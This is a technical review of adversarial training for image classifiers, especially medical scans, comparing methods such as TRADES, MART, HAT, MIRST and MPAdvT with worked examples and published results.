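In *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019) examined why adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images. Their adversarially trained network classified every CIFAR-10 training image correctly, with and without an attack. On new images, its clean accuracy was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for ordinary training. They concluded that the network was large enough to be both accurate and robust, and that the lower clean accuracy came from poor generalisation. The evidence is suggestive but not decisive, because large networks can also memorise random labels.

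A constructed problem shows how more robust training can generalise worse. The correct function is a staircase. Almost all examples lie at whole numbers, where the answer equals the number, and small changes to the input don't change the answer. With 40 examples, ordinary training fits a straight line, which is nearly right at whole numbers it hasn't seen. Adversarial training must make the curve flat around each example, which produces irregular steps that miss many of the other points. With 25,000 examples, adversarial training learns the true staircase and outperforms ordinary training.

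With a flat line in place of the staircase, adversarial training does better at every sample size, because the robust solution is also the simple one. The effect on clean accuracy therefore depends on whether robustness makes the pattern simpler or more complicated.

A small linear example from the 2020 paper shows the same harm. A learner has to estimate two weights, whose true values are 1 and 0, and it chooses the smallest weights that fit its data. The original data contain no information about either weight, so it sets both to 0. An extra, correctly labelled example then shows that the weights add up to 1, so the learner changes both to 0.5. This moves the first weight closer to its true value but the second further away. If the two features have variances of 1 and 10, the average squared error rises from 1 to 0.25 + 2.5 = 2.75.

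If too little training data is the main cause of the loss, the gap in clean accuracy should shrink as the training set grows. Raghunathan and colleagues found that it did on CIFAR-10. Tsipras and colleagues reported almost the reverse, with adversarial training helping clean accuracy when there were few examples, especially on handwritten digits, and hurting it when there were many. On the digits, Raghunathan and colleagues instead found that adversarial training helped at every training set size, and they attributed the difference to a better starting point for training. Both patterns may be real, since they cite a proof by Min and colleagues that, against a weak attacker, the gap can first grow and then shrink as data are added.

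A hospital could test whether more data would help by training models on a quarter, half and all of its images, with and without adversarial examples, and comparing their clean accuracy. If the gap between the two kinds of training shrinks steadily as the number of images grows, that would be a good reason to collect more images.

The extra images don't need human labels. In robust self-training, an ordinary network labels a large set of unlabelled images, and a new network then trains adversarially on both these and the original labelled images. Raghunathan and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabelled photographs. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

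| Training | Unlabelled images | No attack | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 95.2 | 0.8 |
| PGD | No | 87.3 | 45.8 |
| Ordinary | Yes | 96.4 | 0.3 |
| PGD | Yes | 91.8 | 58.5 |

The unlabelled images recovered 4.5 of the 7.9 points of clean accuracy lost to PGD training, and also raised adversarial accuracy. But ordinary training improved with the same images too, reaching 96.4%, so the fairest comparison still leaves PGD training 4.6 points behind, at 91.8%. The method provably removes the conflict completely in linear regression without noise, which is a much easier problem. It could suit hospitals, which usually have far more scans than they have labelled, though the new network would inherit the first one's mistakes.

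### Very small datasets

Adversarial training can lower even adversarial accuracy when there are few enough training examples. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang, 2022) proves this for attacks that concentrate on the feature that determines the correct label.

Suppose the useful feature is +6 for ill patients and −6 for healthy ones, and the other 999 features are pure noise with a variance of 1. The attacker can move the useful feature by up to 4.5, so it stays at least 1.5 on the correct side of zero. In adversarial training, the two groups are therefore only 3 apart on this feature instead of 12. With just 50 training examples, chance differences in the noise features now look more useful by comparison, and the relative weight on the useful feature falls to a quarter of its value under ordinary training. According to the formula in the paper's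 theorem, the attack causes errors for about 2% of patients after ordinary training and about 31% after adversarial training.

Clarysse and colleagues found the same effect in photographs of birds when the attacker could brighten or darken the bird. Adversarial training increased errors under attack when there were fewer than about 200 training images, and reduced them when there were more. With 20 images, adversarial training meant that the attack changed slightly fewer of the network's answers, but many more answers were wrong even without an attack. Stopping training early did not prevent the increase in errors. When the attack was motion blur, 50 images were enough for adversarial training to help, but 20 were too few.

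These attacks are visible, and they remove part of the evidence. In medical images, the equivalents would be a shadow over a lesion or blur from a patient moving. A PGD attack instead spreads its change over the whole image, and nobody has shown that training against it backfires in the same way. Dong and colleagues' results on two small medical datasets suggest that it usually doesn't. The table gives their 18-layer ResNet's accuracy in per cent, with PGD at 8/255 as the attack.

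| Task | Training images | Ordinary, clean | PGD-trained, clean | Ordinary, attacked | PGD-trained, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina, two classes | 960 | 71.3 | 58.8 | 0.0 | 43.3 |
| Retina, four classes | 960 | 50.0 | 46.7 | 0.0 | 30.0 |
| Skin, two classes | 2,000 | 64.9 | 61.2 | 12.8 | 35.1 |
| Skin, three classes | 2,000 | 60.0 | 52.0 | 0.4 | 22.4 |

PGD training raised adversarial accuracy and lowered clean accuracy every time. The size of the drop in clean accuracy is uncertain. The retinal test set had only 240 photographs, so the 3.3-point drop on the four-class task amounts to eight photographs. The 12.5-point drop on the two-class task is too large to be chance alone, and the resulting model is not much better than random guessing.

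A dataset of about a thousand images is larger than the photograph datasets on which Clarysse and colleagues saw harm. But a thousand images may include only a few dozen of a rare diagnosis. Clarysse and colleagues also used networks pretrained on a large collection of everyday photographs, so a network trained from scratch might need more images.

### An exception in chest X-rays

Dong and colleagues' 14-disease model, trained on the public ChestX-ray14 collection, is the exception. PGD training raised its clean AUC from 71.0% to 71.4% at 8/255 and to 73.6% at 4/255.

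Dong and colleagues suggest that X-rays look so alike that small perturbations act as data augmentation. If so, the benefit should shrink as real data become plentiful. They trained on 8,000 of the collection's 112,120 X-rays, so there was room for augmentation to help. Han and colleagues' single-set network had far more X-rays to learn from and its AUC fell slightly, which fits the explanation, although the two studies used different images, networks and budgets.

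Similarity between images can't be the whole reason. Retinal photographs also look much alike, and there were far fewer of them to train on, yet PGD training made the retinal classifier worse. One difference is that the retinal photographs were randomly rotated and flipped, while the X-rays were only flipped. Perhaps the X-ray model had too little ordinary augmentation, and adversarial training made up for it. Dong and colleagues don't report training the same network with random noise of the same size or with small rotations, which would show whether the attack itself contributed anything.

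The 0.4-point improvement at 8/255 is too small to mean much. With 2,000 test X-rays, a disease present in 1% of them would have only 20 cases, and the standard error of its AUC would be about 6.6 points. Averaging over 14 diseases reduces the error, but probably not enough to make the improvement convincing. MPAdvT, a variant of adversarial training designed for medical images, had a clean AUC of 70.2% at 8/255 and 72.3% at 4/255, so only the gain at 4/255 appeared with both methods. A budget of 1/255 or 2/255 might have improved clean performance even more, though it would have protected less against attacks.

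### Attempts to reduce the conflict in 2026

In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) traced part of the drop in clean accuracy to training images near the boundary between classes. They selected CIFAR-10 images that an attack could push over the boundary with a tenth of the usual perturbation budget, then varied how strongly training perturbed them. This changed the network's clean accuracy but hardly affected its robustness. Weakening the attack on all the other images made the network much less robust.

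Their method therefore uses a small, fixed perturbation for images near the boundary. It also adds a loss term that works on two randomly altered versions of each image, for example two different crops:

1. Attack both versions.
2. Blend the two attacked versions, say 30% of one and 70% of the other.
3. Blend the network's predictions for the two unattacked versions in the same proportions.
4. Penalise any difference between the prediction for the blended image and the blended prediction.

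The aim is for predictions to change gradually with the image, instead of staying constant up to the edge of the budget and then jumping. The table gives percentage accuracy for an 18-layer ResNet with a budget of 8/255. Cons-AT is an earlier method that makes predictions for two attacked versions of an image agree.

| Dataset | Measure | PGD training | Cons-AT | Robust Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
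| CIFAR-10 | No attack | 82.92 | 83.42 | 83.69 |
| CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack | 46.74 | 47.72 | 47.94 |
| CIFAR-100 | No attack | 56.56 | 58.53 | 58.53 |
| CIFAR-100 | AutoAttack | 25.02 | 25.39 | 25.65 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | No attack | 46.32 | 46.54 | 46.77 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | AutoAttack | 17.07 | 17.60 | 17.88 |

Clean and adversarial accuracy both improved over PGD training on all three datasets, so one doesn't always have to fall when the other rises. But the gains are modest, and the advantage over Cons-AT is about as large as the variation between repeated runs. With a larger network, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 87.54%. Ordinary training of the same architecture reached 95.2% in the 2020 experiments on unlabelled data, so most of the loss in clean accuracy remains.

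None of these tests used medical images, and as with per-image budgets, a hospital would need to check borderline patients separately.

Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, looked for the conflict between clean and adversarial accuracy in the weights of a network pretrained on everyday photographs. They measured which weights had the largest gradients during adversarial training and found that the top 5% accounted for 67.7% of the total. On CIFAR-10, training only those weights gave 3.04 points higher clean accuracy and 2.83 points higher accuracy under PGD than LoRA, a common method that trains small added matrices instead.

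Another experiment in the same paper suggests that robustness and clean accuracy depend on some of the same weights. Setting the top 5% of weights to zero in an adversarially trained network cut accuracy under PGD from 43.60% to 3.70% and clean accuracy from 85.04% to 29.82%.

The network's last layer may add to the conflict between clean and adversarial accuracy. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, shows that the usual last layer is more sensitive to small changes in the features than one that compares each image with the average of each class. This sensitivity helps the network separate similar classes, but it also makes the network easier to attack.

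### What the loss means for patients

Losing a few points of clean accuracy can have very different consequences in a clinic. In a hypothetical example, a hospital uses a classifier to screen 10,000 women for breast cancer, 50 of whom have it, and nobody attacks the images. After ordinary training, the classifier detects 90% of the cancers and clears 90% of the healthy women. After adversarial training, both figures are 86%.

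The hospital can also adjust the classifier's alarm threshold to keep either false alarms or missed cancers at their old level. The table assumes that the scores of women with and without cancer follow bell curves of equal width.

| Training and threshold | Cancers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5 | 995 |
| Adversarial, both rates at 86% | 7 | 1,393 |
| Adversarial, false alarms unchanged | 9 or 10 | 995 |
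| Adversarial, missed cancers unchanged | 5 | about 1,890 |

Depending on the threshold, adversarial training leads to four or five more missed cancers, about 900 more healthy women called back for tests, or something in between. The AUC falls from 96.5% to 93.7%, which many studies would call a small loss.

If the hospital keeps the number of false alarms at 995, the number of missed cancers nearly doubles, but overall accuracy falls only from 90.00% to about 89.95%. Studies of adversarial training for screening should therefore report how many cancers the model detects at a fixed rate of false alarms, on both clean and attacked images.

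The right threshold depends on how the hospital uses the classifier. If a radiologist reviews every alarm, extra false alarms mainly take up time and cause worry, and the hospital may prefer them to missed cancers. If the classifier decides alone which scans a radiologist never sees, nobody may notice a missed cancer until the woman has symptoms. In this example, keeping false alarms unchanged would prevent more missed cancers than it caused only if adversarial training stopped attackers from hiding at least five cancers in every 10,000 screenings.

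## TRADES, which penalises disagreement between clean and perturbed predictions

TRADES is a training loss with a setting that lets a hospital control how much clean accuracy it loses. It adds a penalty to the ordinary loss on clean images, and the penalty grows as the network's predictions for an image and its altered copy diverge. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) derived TRADES in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* by splitting a classifier's errors into two kinds.

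### Clean errors and boundary errors

An attacker can get a wrong diagnosis from an image in two ways. If the model already misclassifies the image, the attacker can leave it alone. If the model is right, the attacker needs a change within the budget that carries the image across the decision boundary, where the model's answer switches. No image belongs to both groups, so

adversarial error = clean error + boundary error

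The boundary error is the share of all images that the model classifies correctly but that lie within the budget of the boundary.

Dong and colleagues' two-class retinal model shows how training can shift errors from one kind to the other. At 8/255, the undefended model had a clean error of 28.7% and a boundary error of 71.3%, which add up to 100%. After PGD adversarial training, the clean error was 41.2% and the boundary error 15.5%, or 56.7% in total. (PGD can miss harmful changes, so the boundary error after training may be higher.)

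Zhang and colleagues use an extreme case to show why the two errors need separate weights. Suppose a diagnosis depends on one measurement between 0 and 1, and the range is divided into alternating healthy and ill strips, each as wide as the attacker's budget. A classifier that has learned the strips makes no clean errors, but every patient is within reach of a boundary, so its adversarial error is 100%. A classifier that calls everyone ill has a clean error of 50%, and its adversarial error is also 50% because no attack can change its output. Adversarial error alone would therefore favour the second classifier, even though it is useless for diagnosis.

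### From counting errors to a smooth loss

Training can't minimise these errors directly because they are counts. A tiny change to the weights usually leaves a count the same, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The usual remedy is to minimise a surrogate instead, a smooth or nearly smooth function that is large when the model is wrong and small when it is right by a clear margin.

In a two-class model, a single score f(x) is positive for "ill" and negative for "healthy", and the label y is correspondingly +1 or −1. The model is right when y × f(x) is positive, and it gives an altered image x′ the same diagnosis as the original when f(x) × f(x′) is positive. The same surrogate loss φ can therefore replace both error counts, using φ(y × f(x)) for clean errors and φ(f(x) × f(x′)/λ) for boundary errors, where λ is a positive constant and only the clean-error term uses the label y.

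The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − a), is one possible surrogate. It costs 0 when a is 2, 0.5 when a is 0.5 and 1.5 when a is −0.5. Every error costs at least 1, so the total never undercounts the errors. For this loss, Zhang and colleagues prove that

adversarial error − lowest possible clean error ≤ excess clean loss + average worst-case penalty

The excess clean loss is the model's average hinge loss on clean images minus the lowest average that any model could reach. If this excess is 0.05 and the average penalty is 0.10, the adversarial error is at most 15 percentage points above the lowest possible clean error. Other common losses, such as the logistic loss, give a similar bound in which a fixed increasing function converts the excess clean loss into an error rate.

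The paper also proves that for some data the two sides of the bound are almost equal, so no bound of this form could be tighter in every case. In a test on handwritten 1s and 3s, the two sides differed by 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points, which Zhang and colleagues call very small. But the adversarial error was only about 0.6%, so the bound was roughly twice the error it was meant to limit.

The guarantee is also limited in practice because it covers two-class models and averages over all possible images, not just the training set. It requires the true worst-case change to each image, which PGD only approximates.

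### The loss and a worked example

For networks that output probabilities, the TRADES loss is usually written as

−ln p_y(x) + β × Σ_k p_k(x) × ln[ p_k(x) / p_k(x′) ]

where p_k(x) is the probability of diagnosis k for the clean image, p_k(x′) is the same for the altered image, and y is the true diagnosis. The part before the plus sign is the ordinary cross-entropy on the clean image. The sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two predictions are identical and grows as they differ. The weight β equals 1/λ.

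Suppose an ill patient's clean scan gets probabilities of 0.8 for "ill" and 0.2 for "healthy", and the altered scan gets 0.4 and 0.6.

- The clean loss is −ln 0.8 = 0.223.
- The divergence is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.4) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.6) = 0.555 − 0.220 = 0.335.
- With β set to 5, the total is 0.223 + 5 × 0.335, or about 1.90.

PGD adversarial training would compute its loss from the altered scan alone, giving −ln 0.4 = 0.916. The two totals are on different scales, so the larger total for TRADES doesn't mean that it is stricter. The PGD loss falls only when the probability of "ill" on the altered scan rises, while the TRADES penalty can also fall when the clean prediction becomes less confident.

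The divergence measures how far a prediction moves, whether or not the diagnosis changes. The table gives three cases for an ill patient.

| "Ill", clean scan | "Ill", altered scan | Diagnosis changes | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.40 | Yes | 0.335 |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | Yes | 0.020 |
| 0.99 | 0.60 | No | 0.459 |

The second patient is a borderline case whose diagnosis the attacker has reversed, yet the penalty is close to zero. This weakens the link with the theory, because the bound requires the penalty for every reversal to be at least a fixed amount. Zhang and colleagues' experiments used cross-entropy between the two predictions, which equals the KL divergence plus a measure of the clean prediction's uncertainty. With two diagnoses, that penalty is at least 0.69 for any reversal. The KL version, which later papers generally give as the TRADES loss, has no such minimum.

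### The algorithm

One training step with TRADES goes as follows.

1. Draw a batch of images with their labels.
2. Compute the network's predictions for the clean images.
3. Copy each image and add faint random noise to the copy, with a standard deviation of 0.001, or about a quarter of a grey level.
4. Run PGD on the copy, using the difference between its prediction and the clean prediction as the loss to raise.
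5. Compute the clean loss from the labels and the penalty from the two predictions.
6. Update the weights to lower the clean loss plus β times the penalty.

The noise is necessary because PGD would never move if it started from the original image. The clean and perturbed predictions are identical there, so the divergence is at its minimum of zero and its gradient is also zero.

The TRADES attack searches for the change that moves the prediction furthest from the clean one, without using the label, whereas the attack in PGD adversarial training searches for the change that makes the true diagnosis least likely. If a network is confidently wrong about a scan and predicts the same probabilities for the altered copy, the penalty is zero, and only the clean loss pushes the network towards the right answer.

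With two diagnoses, the divergence rises whichever way the prediction moves, so the attack tends to keep pushing it in the direction that the initial random noise moved it. In the worked example, an altered scan that raised the probability of "ill" from 0.8 to 0.99 would have a divergence of 0.43, more than the scan that reversed the diagnosis. That image would be no use to an attacker, but training on it still makes the network less sensitive to the pixels involved. Running the attack from several random starts would improve the chance of also finding the harmful change.

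The penalty needs no labels, so a hospital could also apply it to undiagnosed scans, as Zhang and colleagues point out. The clean loss would still need labelled scans.

### What β does

A small β favours clean accuracy and a large one favours stability. Suppose one set of weights gives an ill patient's scan a 0.95 probability of "ill" when clean and 0.45 when altered, while another gives 0.80 and 0.70. With β at 0.1, their losses are 0.11 and 0.23, so training favours the first set, which is more accurate but easy to fool. With β at 1, the losses are 0.64 and 0.25, so training favours the second. In the example with the strips, a β near zero leads to the classifier that labels every strip correctly, and a very large β leads to the one that labels everyone ill.

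Zhang and colleagues varied β on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), and on handwritten digits, with a budget of 0.1. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with PGD as the attack.

| β | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | Digits, clean | Digits, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31 | 26.53 | 99.41 | 91.09 |
| 0.4 | 87.91 | 41.50 | 99.35 | 93.21 |
| 1 | 87.01 | 44.68 | 99.28 | 94.75 |
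| 2 | 85.22 | 48.22 | 99.29 | 95.45 |
| 4 | 82.90 | 50.25 | 99.16 | 95.65 |
| 5 | 81.72 | 50.64 | 99.16 | 95.65 |

On the photographs, each increase in β improves accuracy under attack by less than the one before. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raises accuracy under attack by 18.2. Going from 4 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by 1.2 points and raises accuracy under attack by 0.4, which raises overall accuracy only if more than about three quarters of all images come from an attacker. On the digits, where the task is easy, β hardly affects clean accuracy.

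Zhang and colleagues describe the method as not very sensitive to β and recommend values from 1 to 10. That guidance is too loose for a diagnostic model, because raising β from 1 to 5 increases the share of clean photographs that the network misclassifies from 13.0% to 18.3%, a relative increase of about 40%. Mouton and colleagues set β to 5 for all five of their medical datasets, so their results don't show how much clean accuracy a smaller value would have preserved.

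Choosing β also requires a strong attack. On a larger network, raising β from 1 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 88.64% to 84.92% and raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 49.14% to 56.61%. Under the paper's Carlini-Wagner attack, which barely lowered the accuracy of either network, the order was reversed, with 84.03% for a β of 1 and 81.24% for a β of 6. A weak attack mostly measures clean accuracy, so tuning β with one would lead to a value that is too small. (PGD with 1,000 steps did only slightly more damage than with 20.)

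### A misdescription in the breast cancer literature

Two papers on ARFL, a later method for mammograms, describe the TRADES penalty incorrectly. In *Adversarially Robust Feature Learning for Breast Cancer Diagnosis*, Hao, Arefan and colleagues (2024) write that TRADES regularises "model outputs and true labels". The later version, *Safe Breast Cancer Diagnosis Resilient to Mammographic Adversarial Samples*, attributes ARFL's better results partly to its use of correlation between features and labels, and says TRADES instead uses "prediction-label correlation".

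The TRADES penalty compares the clean and perturbed predictions, and only the clean loss uses the label. If the patient in the worked example were healthy, the clean loss would rise from 0.223 to 1.609, but the divergence between the two predictions would stay at 0.335.

Hao and colleagues correctly state elsewhere in the same paper that TRADES uses KL divergence, so they may well have run the right method and described it loosely. In that case, their scores would still be valid. Their explanation of the scores is weaker because it relies on a contrast between two kinds of correlation with the label, and TRADES uses neither.

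### MART: more weight on misclassified images

Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, asked whether all training images contribute equally to robustness. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with PGD and picked out the 13% of training images it misclassified even without an attack, along with an equal number it got right. They then retrained the network, leaving one group or the other unaltered. Leaving the misclassified images unaltered greatly reduced robustness on new images, while doing the same with the others made little difference.

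How they attacked the misclassified images hardly mattered, as a one-step attack did about as well as ten steps of PGD. The loss mattered more. Adding a TRADES-style penalty for those images improved robustness considerably. Their method, MART (misclassification aware adversarial training), therefore scales the penalty by how wrong the clean prediction is:

boosted loss on the altered image + λ × divergence × (1 − p_y(x))

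Here λ sets the weight of the penalty, as β does in TRADES. If the model gives the true diagnosis a probability of 0.8 on the clean scan, the divergence counts at a fifth of its full weight, rising to four fifths if the probability is 0.2.

The boosted loss adds a second term to cross-entropy, −ln(1 − the highest probability of any wrong diagnosis), which increases as the model assigns more probability to the likeliest wrong diagnosis. With only two diagnoses, one minus the wrong diagnosis's probability is the true diagnosis's probability, so the second term doubles the cross-entropy. In a two-class medical model, its only effect is therefore to give the loss more weight relative to the penalty.

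MART also differs from TRADES because it uses the label to generate its attack and has no separate loss on clean images. On CIFAR-10 with a large network, its accuracy was close to that of TRADES on clean images (84.17% versus 84.22%) and higher under a Carlini-Wagner attack (54.58% versus 51.98%). Robust overfitting was also milder with MART.

MART could be less suited to medical datasets. When the task is hard and there are few images, the network misclassifies many of them, so the penalty carries a lot of weight, and a network can reduce the penalty to zero by giving every image the same prediction. This may be why Dong and colleagues' MART model for retinal photographs was hardly better than guessing. Some misclassified scans will also be mislabelled, and MART increases the penalty on those too. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* reports that restraining what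 a network learns from hard examples helps adversarial training more than ordinary training.

### HAT: helper examples that limit the margin

Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022), in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, found that adversarial training pushes the decision boundary much further from the images in some directions than the perturbation budget requires, which reduces clean accuracy. Their method, HAT (helper-based adversarial training), adds an extra loss to TRADES to keep the boundary closer.

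The extra loss uses a helper example for each image x. If the attack adds a change δ, the helper is x + 2δ. Its label is the class that an ordinary, undefended network predicts for x + δ, which is often the wrong diagnosis. With a budget of 4/255, a pixel that the attack raises from grey level 100 to 104 becomes 108 in the helper. The network therefore learns to keep its diagnosis up to 104 and to change it by the time the pixel reaches 108.

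According to *HALO* (2025), a paper on detecting unfamiliar inputs, HAT strikes a better balance than TRADES while keeping similar adversarial accuracy. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) reports that HAT scores 84.90% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 49.08% under attack. The method makes sense if a perturbation of twice the training budget can change what an image shows. A change of eight grey levels doesn't turn a healthy retina into a diseased one, so on medical images the helper labels are mostly false, and training on them gives up robustness just beyond the training budget by design. On Dong and colleagues' four-class retinal task, HAT kept hardly any accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

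### Improvements on TRADES in 2025 and 2026

Newer methods have improved on TRADES for everyday photographs, mostly in small steps. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) presents RPAT++, which reached 82.63% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 56.27% under 20-step PGD. TRADES scored 82.90% and 50.25% in Wang and colleagues' 2020 tests of MART, on a similar 18-layer network but with a different training recipe. RPAT++ beat ReBAT, the strongest earlier method in the 2025 paper, by only 0.5 points on clean images and 0.3 under AutoAttack. In the same paper, using a larger budget in the later part of ReBAT's training lowered clean accuracy by 4.5 points and raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.2.

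*Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) reports somewhat larger gains for its method, HICAT. On a 50-layer ResNet, HICAT scored 1.7 points higher than an earlier method, DHAT, on clean images and 1.3 points higher under AutoAttack. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, it scored 1.2 points higher than DHAT on clean images.

Wang and colleagues question the principle of penalising any change in the prediction, as TRADES does. Their Robust Alignment method aims for gradual change instead, ideally so that half the perturbation moves each layer's output half as far. They report a better balance between clean and adversarial accuracy than four common baselines and 14 more specialised methods. Their argument seems reasonable for borderline scans, where a small change to the image may justify a small change in the probability.

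Wang and colleagues' sparse fine-tuning method updates about 5% of a pretrained network's weights and can use TRADES or MART as its loss. It needs less memory than training every weight, but each step takes as much computation because the method still calculates the full gradient.

Extra data has helped more than any of these changes to the loss. In results that Wang and colleagues collected for the MART paper, a network trained with the TRADES loss and robust self-training on 500,000 unlabelled photographs reached 89.70% accuracy on clean images and 63.10% under 20-step PGD. A somewhat deeper network trained with TRADES on only the labelled photographs reached 84.22% and 56.40%.

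## MIRST, which trains on several perturbed copies of each image

MIRST (multi-instance robust self-training) trains a network on each clean image and four altered copies taken from one PGD run. Sun, Xian and colleagues designed it for small medical datasets and tested it on breast ultrasound images in *MIRST-DM* (2022). It is named after robust self-training, which relies on unlabelled images, but MIRST uses none.

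### Robust self-training with unlabelled images

*Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) introduced robust self-training, in which an ordinary network labels extra images to help train a second network adversarially. The first network is easy to attack, but its labels are usable because it is accurate on clean images. Carmon and colleagues trained the second network with TRADES.

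Most of the benefit comes from the images rather than their labels. Carmon and colleagues removed the labels from 531,000 extra images in SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs. Adding these to 73,000 labelled training images raised adversarial accuracy by 4 to 10 points, and restoring the true labels added at most one more. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) similarly reports that unlabelled images gave over 95% of the improvement that the same number of labelled ones would have.

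A hospital archive also contains scans that are irrelevant to the task. Carmon and colleagues prove, in a simple statistical model, that self-training can still succeed but needs more relevant images. If half the archive is irrelevant, self-training needs twice as many relevant scans, and therefore four times as many scans in total.

Raghunathan and colleagues write the loss as a weighted sum of four parts:

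α × clean loss on labelled images + β × adversarial loss on labelled images + γ × clean loss on unlabelled images + λ × adversarial loss on unlabelled images

Both uses of the unlabelled images matter. On CIFAR-10, a version that used them only to penalise unstable predictions reached 83.2% accuracy on clean images and 56.5% under PGD attack. The full method with TRADES reached 89.7% and 63.1%.

### The version without unlabelled images

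Sun and colleagues set γ and λ to zero so that every defence in their comparison would train on the same labelled images. The remaining loss is the clean loss plus the loss on the worst altered copy, weighted equally, so the method is the same as mixed adversarial training. There is no self-training, because no network labels any images.

The evidence for robust self-training therefore doesn't apply to this version. The proof that robust self-training removes the conflict between clean and adversarial accuracy in linear regression depends on the unlabelled data. Raghunathan and colleagues also found that the method improved clean accuracy about three times as much with a small labelled set as with a large one, so unlabelled scans might help most in the small-dataset setting for which Sun and colleagues designed MIRST.

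### The MIRST loss

MIRST replaces the single altered copy with four, x₁ to x₄. Its loss is

L(x, y) + α × [0.34 L(x₁, y) + 0.28 L(x₂, y) + 0.22 L(x₃, y) + 0.16 L(x₄, y)]

where α balances the clean and adversarial parts. Sun and colleagues set it to 1. Suppose the loss is 0.2 on the clean image and 0.4, 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3 on the four copies. The weighted average over the copies is 0.76, so the total is 0.96. A loss that used only the strongest copy would be 0.2 + 1.3 = 1.5.

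Sun and colleagues argue that with few training images, it is hard to fit a network with a smooth boundary around both a clean image and a distant altered one, and that the intermediate copies help by filling in the transition and adding training images. This is plausible, but four copies of one scan contain much less new information than scans of four new patients. The experiments also don't include training on four copies perturbed at equal strength, which would show whether the intermediate strengths matter.

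The copies may be weaker than this argument requires. According to the paper's formulas, PGD runs for ten steps from the clean image, and the four copies are the results of the first four steps. The loss would then never include the strongest image, which comes from the end of the run. The paper gives no step size for training. If it was 0.001, as in the test attacks, the fourth copy differs from the original by at most one grey level per pixel. Reaching the full budget of 5/255 in four steps would require a step size of at least 0.0049.

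The extra copies add fairly little computation, because the attack produces them anyway. With ten attack steps, MIRST needs about 15 gradient computations per image, compared with 12 for mixed training on one altered copy.

### MPAdvT, which varies the attack between batches

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Diagnostic Models by Adversarial Attack*, had already proposed training on attacks of different strengths. A fixed budget, they argue, leaves the network either too easy to fool or too inaccurate. In their method, MPAdvT (multi-perturbations adversarial training), the trainer draws three random numbers for each batch:

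- The first decides, with even odds, whether to attack the batch or leave it clean.
- The second sets the budget, between 0.01 and 0.04 (about 3 to 10 grey levels).
- The third sets the number of PGD steps, from one to five.

MPAdvT is therefore another form of mixed adversarial training. Unlike MIRST, it uses one attack strength per batch and makes only one version of each image.

The table gives accuracy in per cent. The attack is four steps of PGD at 4/255.

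| Training | Attacked | Skin lesions | Retina | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 87.5 | 89.0 | 86.5 |
| Ordinary | Yes | 0.0 | 0.0 | 45.0 |
| PGD, fixed budget | Yes | 80.2 | 25.0 | 81.6 |
| MPAdvT | Yes | 82.4 | 31.1 | 83.9 |

MPAdvT beat training with a fixed budget by 2 to 6 points on all three tasks, but the comparison omits the defended models' accuracy on clean images, so it is unclear whether varying the budget reduced the usual drop in clean accuracy. The attack also used only four steps, which makes it a weak test.

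Another result suggests that the defended models may have been giving nearly every image the same diagnosis. Xu and colleagues applied increasing blur, rotation, artificial snow and other damage to the test images, and counted how often the diagnosis changed from one level to the next. The rates for the undefended models were 9.5%, 12.4% and 38.1%, in the table's order, and MPAdvT reduced them to 0.0%, 0.0% and 0.3%. A model that gave every image the same diagnosis would also score 0.0%, though Xu and colleagues present the low rates as robustness.

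### The drop-max layer

Most convolutional networks shrink their feature maps with max pooling, which slides a small window across each map and passes on only the largest value at each position. Sun and colleagues consider these values too sensitive to perturbations, so they replaced the first max-pooling layer with a drop-max layer, which passes on the second-largest value instead.

Suppose a three-by-three window contains the values 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. Max pooling outputs 0.9 and drop-max outputs 0.7. If an attack raises only the largest value, from 0.9 to 1.4, max pooling outputs 1.4 and drop-max still outputs 0.7. But if the attack raises every value by 0.1, both outputs rise by 0.1.

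If no value in the window changes by more than some amount, neither the largest nor the second-largest value can change by more than that amount. In the worst case, drop-max is therefore no better than max pooling against a change spread over the whole window, which PGD typically produces. It does better against isolated spikes, but these are less common than one might expect. In ResNet-50, the 50-layer network that Sun and colleagues used, the first filters cover seven by seven pixels, so changing one pixel alters up to 16 neighbouring values in each map.

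Other studies disagree about whether max pooling is harmful. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness from Feature Maps of Convolutional Layers* (2022) reports that it does little to dampen perturbations and recommends average pooling, although the two performed about equally well in some of its networks. *The Theoretical Expressiveness of Maxpooling* (2022) found that replacing max pooling with convolutions lowered adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10, but it tested only the one-step FGSM attack. Neither study tried pooling that passes on the second-largest value.

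### SimCLR pretraining

Sun and colleagues started from networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. Ordinary pretraining teaches a network to predict the photographs' labels, while SimCLR uses no labels and teaches it to recognise when two images are versions of the same photograph.

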